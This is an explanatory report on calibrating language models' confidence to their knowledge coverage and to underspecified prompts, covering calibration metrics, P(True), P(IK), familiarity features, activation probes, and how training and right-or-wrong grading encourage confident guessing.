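# Coverage-aware calibration: matching a language model's confidence to what it knows and what the prompt specifies

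## What does it mean for confidence to match knowledge and instructions?

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by producing a likely continuation. Each answer comes with some indication of confidence, which may be a probability inside the program, a percentage in the reply, or only the tone of the sentence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the answers are correct. It can fail because training did not cover the subject well enough or because the request omits something the answer depends on. Coverage-aware calibration is the attempt to lower the model's confidence in both situations.

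A question about an obscure fact can produce the first kind of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

In the second kind, the prompt leaves out information needed to answer the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. One of its prompts describes a college counselor advising Betty and James, then asks which of them wants to major in science or engineering. The prompt does not contain the answer, but the small open model OLMo 7B answered "Betty" and quoted as support a sentence about her interest in computer science that was not in the prompt.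 More training data would not have supplied the missing fact. The paper also gives a higher-stakes illustration, without a model's answer, in which a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight.

Both of those models are old now, but newer ones have the same habit. In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five newer open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key name or reference removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

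"Coverage-aware calibration" is a descriptive label, not the established name of a method, and work with the same aim appears under several other headings. Research on knowledge boundaries covers which facts a model has and whether its confidence reflects that. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), for example, judges factual knowledge partly by how well confidence estimates track accuracy. Research on evidence sufficiency covers whether the available information settles the answer. One branch of it calibrates confidence separately for each evidence state, meaning a question together with the particular facts given to the model. Clarification research covers when a model should ask the user a question. These literatures use some of the same words, especially "coverage", to mean different things.

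### Calibration and the signals it applies to

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers rather than a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one of them gives low confidence to most of its errors, it is much more useful, because its user knows which answers to check.

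But confidence according to what? Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals. The first is token probability. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one given the request $x$ and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product

$$P(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

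The probability of a longer answer is a product of more factors below one, so researchers often take the $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. The product is the probability of one particular wording, and a model that is confident in a fact may still divide its probability among several wordings.

The second signal is verbalised confidence, where the model states a number or a phrase such as "80% sure". Anyone can elicit it on nearly any task without access to the model's internals, but the result depends on how the prompt is worded. The third signal is behaviour, such as hedging, expressing doubt or declining to answer. Ordinary users mostly see only this last signal.

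A fourth measure of confidence is output consistency, the share of answers that agree when researchers ask the model the same question many times. The answers about Kalai's birthday would score low because the model gave three different dates in three attempts. Each date alone still looks like a plain statement of fact.

A claim that a model is well calibrated means little unless it specifies the confidence signal, because signals from the same model can differ widely in calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared verbalised confidence and token probability on a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages and in English. The two were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Both results are very poor, but a test in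 English alone would have suggested that the choice of signal hardly mattered. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found a larger difference on 1,500 short factual questions. Their Qwen model's verbalised confidence was near certainty whether or not the answer was right, and so was the probability it gave to "true" when asked to verify its own answer. Output consistency had a calibration error of 0.251, compared with at least 0.70 for the other two signals.

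### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half on familiar subjects and half on obscure ones. It gets 95% of the familiar questions right and 45% of the obscure ones, for a total of 475 + 225 = 700 correct answers. A "flat" version of the model assigns 70% confidence to every answer. A "grouped" version assigns 95% to its answers on familiar subjects and 45% to the rest. Both versions give the same answers, so their accuracy is the same even though their confidence differs.

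The usual measure of calibration cannot separate them either. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All of the flat model's answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is zero, the same as the grouped model's. But the flat model's confidence is 25 points too low on every familiar question and 25 points too high on every obscure one, and the two errors cancel. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a constant prediction equal to overall accuracy always gets a perfect calibration score, even though it contains no information about any particular question.

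ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives half its answers 62% confidence and gets 72% of those right, and gives the other half 68% confidence and gets 58% right. With a single bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 65% raises the ECE to 0.10.

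The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If an answer's true chance of being correct is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

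Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when $p = q$. Reporting anything other than the true chance makes the expected score worse, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The two models get different Brier scores. The flat model scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The grouped model scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the familiar half and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 on the obscure half, for an average of 0.1475. The difference, 0.0625, is 0.25², the square of the flat model's 25-point error in each group. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) splits the expected Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss is the penalty for giving the same confidence to questions with different chances of success. The flat model has no calibration loss,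 so all of its avoidable error, the 0.0625, is grouping loss.

A Brier score alone doesn't show why it is high. The grouped model scores worse on obscure questions (0.2475) than on familiar ones (0.0475), even though its confidence is exactly right in both groups. The difference arises because the model's accuracy on obscure questions is closer to 50%. Comparing Brier scores across question sets of different difficulty is therefore risky.

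AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win.

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $p^{-}$ that of the incorrect one, with ties counting half. The flat model produces only ties, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The grouped model gets about 0.80. The unprompted hedging that Sadi and colleagues coded in their five models reached 0.56, barely better than the flat model. AUROC is limited because it uses only the order of the confidences. If the grouped model's confidence were 99% on familiar questions and 98% on obscure ones, its AUROC would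 still be 0.80, even though more than half of its 98% answers would be wrong.

The difference matters in practice when a model must answer only if its confidence is at least, say, 80%. The grouped model then answers the 500 familiar questions and makes 25 errors, while the flat model answers nothing. At a 70% threshold, the flat model answers everything and makes 300 errors, while the grouped model's results stay the same. No threshold makes the flat model useful, even though its ECE is perfect. However, the grouped model withholds 225 answers on obscure subjects that would have been correct.

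Real models behave something like the flat one. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the consistency of its outputs. Confidence matched accuracy closely over the whole set, but less closely for less famous people. When the team split the set by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for nearly all Indians and Chinese people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found overconfidence on average, with more of it on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest, which is the flat model's pattern of error. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched for regions where a model's bias differs, without defining those regions in advance. They often found them across twelve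 models and four benchmarks, but some combinations of model and benchmark showed roughly the same bias throughout.

The example makes the large assumption that the grouped model can tell which group a question belongs to, and its two groups are crude. The model presumably knows some of the obscure questions perfectly well and has no chance on others, so 0.1475 is irreducible only for a model that can't make finer distinctions than familiar and obscure.

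### Three things called "coverage"

In this report's title, "coverage" means knowledge coverage, the extent to which a model learned enough in training to answer a given question. In the example, it is high for the familiar half and low for the obscure half. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses "knowledge coverage" differently, for the number of distinct answers to which a model gives more than a minimal probability.

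Research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, uses "coverage" for the share of questions answered. The subtitle of *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*, "Balancing Coverage and Risk", uses the word this way, with risk meaning the error rate among the answers given. "Share answered" is a clearer term for this kind of coverage. Sadi and colleagues' five models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. With the key reference missing, they answered 66.3% and got 52.0% of those wrong. A high share answered is not evidence of good knowledge coverage, because a model that knows little but never declines has a share of 100%.

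The third sense of "coverage" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. Coverage here is the rate at which the set contains the right answer. The user picks a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, such as 10%. The method scores candidates on test questions with known answers and finds a cutoff that the right answer scores above in at least $1-\alpha$ of cases. For each new question, it returns every candidate that scores above the cutoff. *CoVeR* (2025), for example, builds a coverage guarantee into how a model chooses its next tokens.

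A conformal guarantee may reveal very little about what the model knows. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that a method can always reach its target by returning the largest possible set. For example, a list of all 366 dates is certain to contain Kalai's birthday. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the test questions. In that work's translation experiments, coverage fell up to 8% short of a 90% target, probably because this assumption failed. Like ECE, the standard guarantee is an average, so it can hide differences between kinds of questions. If familiar and obscure questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for 99% of the familiar ones and 81% of the obscure ones meet a 90% target.

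### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

The other half of the problem is what the prompt specifies. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) give the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. The question is how many she has now. In algebra, this is $y = x_0 - x_1$ with $x_1 = 1$, which can't be solved without $x_0$, the number she started with. A question like this, which is clear in meaning but lacks information needed for the answer, is underspecified. An ambiguous request goes wrong earlier, in the translation into algebra, because it has more than one reasonable reading. Each reading gives a different set of equations, and each set may be solvable.

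Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend this to problems with several missing facts and give a usable test of prompt completeness. A prompt is complete if the answer is the same in every situation consistent with what it says. If the answer varies, for example because the dog might weigh 4 kilograms or 40, something is missing. They also argue that omissions are harder to notice than ambiguity. The words of an ambiguous request support competing readings, but nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing, and a model can fill the gap with a typical value without mentioning it.

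Papers differ on how to separate ambiguity from underspecification. *LHAW* (2026), on long tasks for software agents, uses the same two categories. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats ambiguity as one type of underspecification, and Kirichenko and colleagues divide underspecified questions into those with an unclear intent and those with an incomplete context. Some requests are also hard to classify under any scheme. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" may be a clear question that lacks a country, or a question with one reading per country. The distinction is still worth keeping because a useful reply can often cover each reading of an ambiguous request, while a reply about the dose for an unspecified dog can't list every case, and a formula is about the best it can offer.

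An incomplete prompt can still justify some confidence, which should match the odds that the model's guess about the missing information is right. Huang and colleagues gave a Qwen model multiple-choice medical cases with only the opening information about the patient. It chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% with the full record. The typical diagnosis is often the true one. Calibrated confidence on the short version would therefore be around 60%, and a model that reported 90% would be overconfident even on the cases it happened to get right.

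Statisticians have long distinguished epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, like the next roll of a die, and no amount of data removes it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify the uncertainty from ambiguous and underspecified inputs as aleatoric and irreducible. They recommend abstaining on such inputs and using retrieval or further training to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

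That assignment makes sense for a program that must respond to one fixed input, but it fits a conversation badly. No further training would reveal the dog's weight, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet the owner could supply the weight in a few seconds, so it is also easy to reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that the same gap is epistemic while the model can still ask another question and aleatoric once it commits to an answer. They propose treating underspecification as a separate source of uncertainty, but grant that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic remains useful in other settings, such as choosing which data to train on.

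The pair can still help decide when a clarifying question is worth asking. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) looks for requests where the user's intent is unclear but the model knows enough to respond once the user explains. The dog owner's question fits that description because the user can supply the one missing number, but the question about Kalai's birthday doesn't, because the user has nothing to add.

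## Can a model tell whether its training covers a question?

Only the model can detect the problem with a question like the one about Kalai's birthday, and to do so it needs some signal of knowledge coverage, either before or after it answers. Researchers have tried several signals, and nearly all of them carry some information. But most measure something close to coverage instead, such as how familiar a name is, how hard a question is for everyone, or how strongly the model favors one answer.

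### Frequency in the training text

A fact that the training text repeats thousands of times is easier to learn than one it contains once. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) credits Mallen and colleagues (2023) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) with this account of factual recall, in which a model learns rare facts only if it is large enough and the data repeats them. That would explain why Mistral-7B's confidence in birth dates was less reliable for less famous people.

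How often something appears in the training text is more useful for explaining a model's errors than for predicting them. Few developers publish that text, so outsiders usually can't count appearances, and a trained model has no list of the documents it learned from. Counting a name can also mislead about a particular fact, because a politician may appear in a million documents, only two of which mention where her mother was born.

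Models can also be poorly calibrated on widely circulated facts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* tested models on 7,731 facts from a collection weighted toward information likely to appear in training data. For each fact, the researchers wrote one statement per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the model's probability for each statement, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and took the largest as the model's confidence. Most models were overconfident on these facts.

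### P(True) and P(IK)

One can also ask the model instead of counting documents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) defined two signals that later work still uses. For one of them, P(True), the model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

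With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples mostly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though more for short answers than for code and long mathematical solutions. The task is hard partly because the model is judging an answer it already gave a high enough probability to generate. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

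These models had only had their initial training on text, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that the methods might work less well after further training for a specific purpose. The newer Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested is a severe example, since its P(True) was nearly certain even for wrong answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted chance that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives an answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was 20/30. They then added an output for P(IK) to the model and trained the whole model to predict it. A high P(IK) doesn't always reflect knowledge, because some questions are easy to guess. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name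 a composite number up to 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

These results come from the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers to it were right.

| Test questions | AUROC / Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC / Brier score, trained on four tasks |
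|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its level of confidence did not carry over to the new task. Adding arithmetic to the training data improved the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low P(IK) to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

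P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is in general. To check, the team trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly, and 0.408 on the 826 that only B did. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about six points. We shouldn't expect a huge gap on borderline questions like these, but a good measure of a model's own coverage would surely show a larger one.

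P(IK) also depended on evidence in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

### Agreement among answers

Output consistency needs no extra training and no answer key. If a model really knows a fact, it should give the same answer each time, and also when the wording changes. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* tested the second part with five phrasings $i$ of each statement. Its best-calibrated measure was

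$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y})\, c_i$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the final answer, $y_i$ the answer under phrasing $i$, and $c_i$ the model's confidence under that phrasing. A phrasing that leads to a different answer contributes zero. For Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the calibration error from 0.114 to 0.034, measured with a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. For the smallest model in the same family, the error fell from 0.247 to 0.083. The model was choosing from a fixed list of candidates, however, and ordinary users don't supply one.

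Low agreement among a model's sampled answers exposes errors that vary from sample to sample, but agreement can't distinguish an error the model repeats every time from something it knows. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B to each of a set of trivia questions. Among the questions the model never got right, some drew scattered wrong answers ("dispersed wrong"), while others drew the same wrong answer repeatedly ("stably wrong").

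Their response is surprising. They train a model to state a confidence that reflects its internal belief, and for questions it always gets wrong the target is

$$0.25 \times (1 - \text{share of abstentions}) \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the wrong answers}}{\log 10}\right)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. Ten different wrong answers give a target of 0, and ten identical ones give 0.25. This is backwards for users, because it trains the model to be more confident in the errors that are hardest to catch. It still worked better than training on the plain share of correct answers, with an average ECE for Llama of 7.5% rather than 10.2% on two question sets.

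### Familiar names

Some researchers have looked for the signal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) broke these down with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

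They found features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men". The features also affected behaviour. The team added a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$ with some strength $\alpha$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

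Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions, and also a question about a well-known player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case led the model to invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. The team had found these directions in the base model, before it was trained to hold a conversation, so chat training probably taught the model to decline by using a distinction it already had.

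Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude, which declines to answer by default and answers only when features for familiar subjects suppress that default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains how this can go wrong. When the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, the default is still suppressed and the model invents an answer. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would fit this explanation, though that test examined only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

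Later work found the familiarity signal in more models and showed that they don't always use it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, models wrote fluent biographies of made-up athletes even though the names could be identified as unknown almost perfectly from the models' activations. Gemma-4-12B made better use of the signal under the same prompts. It declined to write a biography in all five attempts for 24 of 42 made-up athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, but also for 7 of 42 well-known ones.

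*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that those seven mistaken refusals were concentrated among the well-known athletes with the weakest familiarity signal. The signal separated refused from answered names with an AUROC of 0.955, although an estimate based on seven cases is rough. Pushing Gemma's activations one way along the familiarity direction made it decline every question about well-known athletes, and pushing them the other way stopped it from declining any about unknown or made-up athletes.

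Models can therefore act on a familiarity signal, but it reflects whether they recognise a name, not whether their training covers a particular fact about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* concludes that even small models recognise names well, but that only larger models know the facts behind them. A familiarity signal should therefore work well for invented people and badly for minor facts about famous ones, which is where the misfires occur in Anthropic's account.

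### Probes that predict success

Researchers can train a linear probe to predict correctness directly. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted on questions whose outcomes are already known. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would solve maths and coding problems. This method is similar to P(IK), but it leaves the model unchanged. Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) had earlier found strong results on factual questions and weaker ones on maths, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 on word problems.

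For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new probe scored 0.79 on maths, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words in the question and 0.67 for one that used only the question's length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, length alone (0.73) beat the linear probe (0.68). Using the probes to send each problem to a suitable model still matched the best single model on one maths benchmark, at up to 70% lower cost.

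Such probes may detect the model's own ability or only the difficulty of the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two using competition problems for which they had both students' results and the models' own. Probes recovered the difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations thus encode what people find hard more clearly than what the model will get wrong. Still, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, which is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the six-point gap in P(IK).

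Other work from 2026 tests how much hidden activations add to information available without them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of these activations with predictors based only on the prompt, including the question's category. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better overall, a difference within the noise, and 2.5 points worse on obscure subjects. The activations did encode whether the model would refuse or invent an answer. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that information, but it need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

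*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a stronger baseline that included signals from the model's output. Adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. The gains were at most 0.004 on a task about identifiers that might or might not exist in a database, but the baseline was already nearly perfect on that task.

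*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty. The activations could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

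Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, using multiple-choice questions from three sources: about 10,000 on academic subjects, more than 100,000 on medicine, and 120,000 program-generated arithmetic problems. Versions with four or ten options brought the total to five datasets.

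They split each dataset by topic and used about 90% of the questions for training. The test questions covered computer science, history and philosophy in the academic set; ophthalmology, physiology and skin in the medical set; and easy multiplication in the arithmetic set. They chose the splits so that the models were about equally accurate on the training and test topics, so a difference in difficulty can't explain much of a difference in confidence.

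The models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. This let the researchers compute two quantities exactly from the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_M$ of the $M$ options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

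Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its percentage chance of answering a question correctly, without answering it. They then added a small set of adjustable weights and a linear probe at the end of the network, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. They repeated this five times for each model and dataset. The adjusted model can no longer answer questions, so it serves as a separate predictor.

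Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics from 0.04 to 0.73, with improvement for every model and every dataset. But the results differed by topic, most visibly in Qwen3.5-9B. On arithmetic, its trained confidence tracked accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than output consistency (0.84). On medicine, it tracked consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its accuracy often did.

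The best explanation is distance from the training questions. Easy multiplication was not a training category, but it falls between easy addition and medium multiplication, which both were. Ophthalmology is not that close to any training category. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic and medical questions, the models' confidence tracked consistency instead of accuracy. They also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The farther a question was from them, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

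The two abilities also developed at different times. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, it later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this never carried over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare the later ability to that of an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and remembers which kinds it gets wrong. Judging consistency is more like introspection, because the model can do it from its own internal state on any subject. But a model may repeat a falsehood from its training text as consistently as a truth, and in that case its internal state contains no sign of the error.

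The probe used the same final layer from which the model computes its answer probabilities, so it could have been picking up those probabilities. To test this, the team retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency but largely lost its close match with accuracy on arithmetic, the opposite of what a leak from the final layer would produce.

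These results may explain why Li, He and colleagues' odd target worked. A model can learn to report how settled its answers are because that information is available inside it. To report zero confidence in a belief it holds firmly, it would need information that it may not have.

The increase from 0.04 to 0.73 needs careful interpretation, because the first number comes from the models' stated confidence and the second from a probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues got useful predictions from unmodified models, so part of the improvement probably comes from reading activations instead of asking the model. Correlation also measures whether confidence rises with accuracy, not whether it is at the right level. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor at reduced numerical precision, so larger models might do better.

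It is also unclear how well Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes work on problems unlike those they were trained on. Their test problems came mostly from the same datasets as their training problems, which is the favourable condition in Yax and colleagues' experiment. P(IK)'s performance collapsed on story completion after training on trivia, so the probes could also fail on less similar problems.

The lack of written reasoning is probably the more serious limit, since many current models reason at length before they answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-20B did on maths. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest setting to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so much of the information was still there but harder to extract. But a signal taken before the first word can't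 include what the model works out later, and its success may depend more on that later work when it reasons for longer.

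## Why are models overconfident, and how can their confidence be corrected?

Many models contain some information about when they are likely to be wrong, but their answers often don't reflect it. This is in large part because of how developers train and test them.

### How training affects confidence

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, and one that appears only once is hard to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors need not be overconfident, though. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every date in the year is nearly always wrong but still perfectly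 calibrated.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, and seems to remove some of its calibration. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three small open models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to follow requests, on three multiple-choice tests. It measured confidence by the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other options. ECE rose in all nine comparisons. On a test of academic subjects, Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed at about 60%, but its ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223.

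Verbalised confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them, because the pretrained models had often stated confidence that was far too low. The pretrained Llama model got 82% of grade-school science questions right with an average stated confidence of 49%. Instruction tuning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its average confidence to 90%. The model went from underconfident to overconfident, but its ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. Instruction tuning therefore worsened the calibration of these models' token probabilities, but generally not of their stated confidence.

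Post-training often includes preference training. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours confidence and detail over accuracy, the language model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. There is some evidence that rewards favour confidence. A 2024 study by Leng and colleagues, cited in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), found that standard reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence.

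Correcting that bias may not be enough. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to make the reward depend on whether confidence matches correctness. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the resulting models on trivia, the models' ECEs were 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the 0.346 of an ordinary Llama model that stated its confidence.

### Tests that reward guessing

Grading gives developers another reason to train models that guess. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply with some invented details.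 Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification, which would be the best reply to the dog owner.

Their proposal is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of every question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

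$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain and score 0. Under ordinary grading, where $t$ is 0, the same guess has an expected score of 0.4.

The rule can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the grouped model is right on 95% of familiar subjects and 45% of obscure ones. Under ordinary grading, it scores 475 points if it answers only the familiar half and 700 if it answers everything. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering only the familiar half scores 475 − 25 × 3 = 400 and answering everything scores 700 − 300 × 3 = −200.

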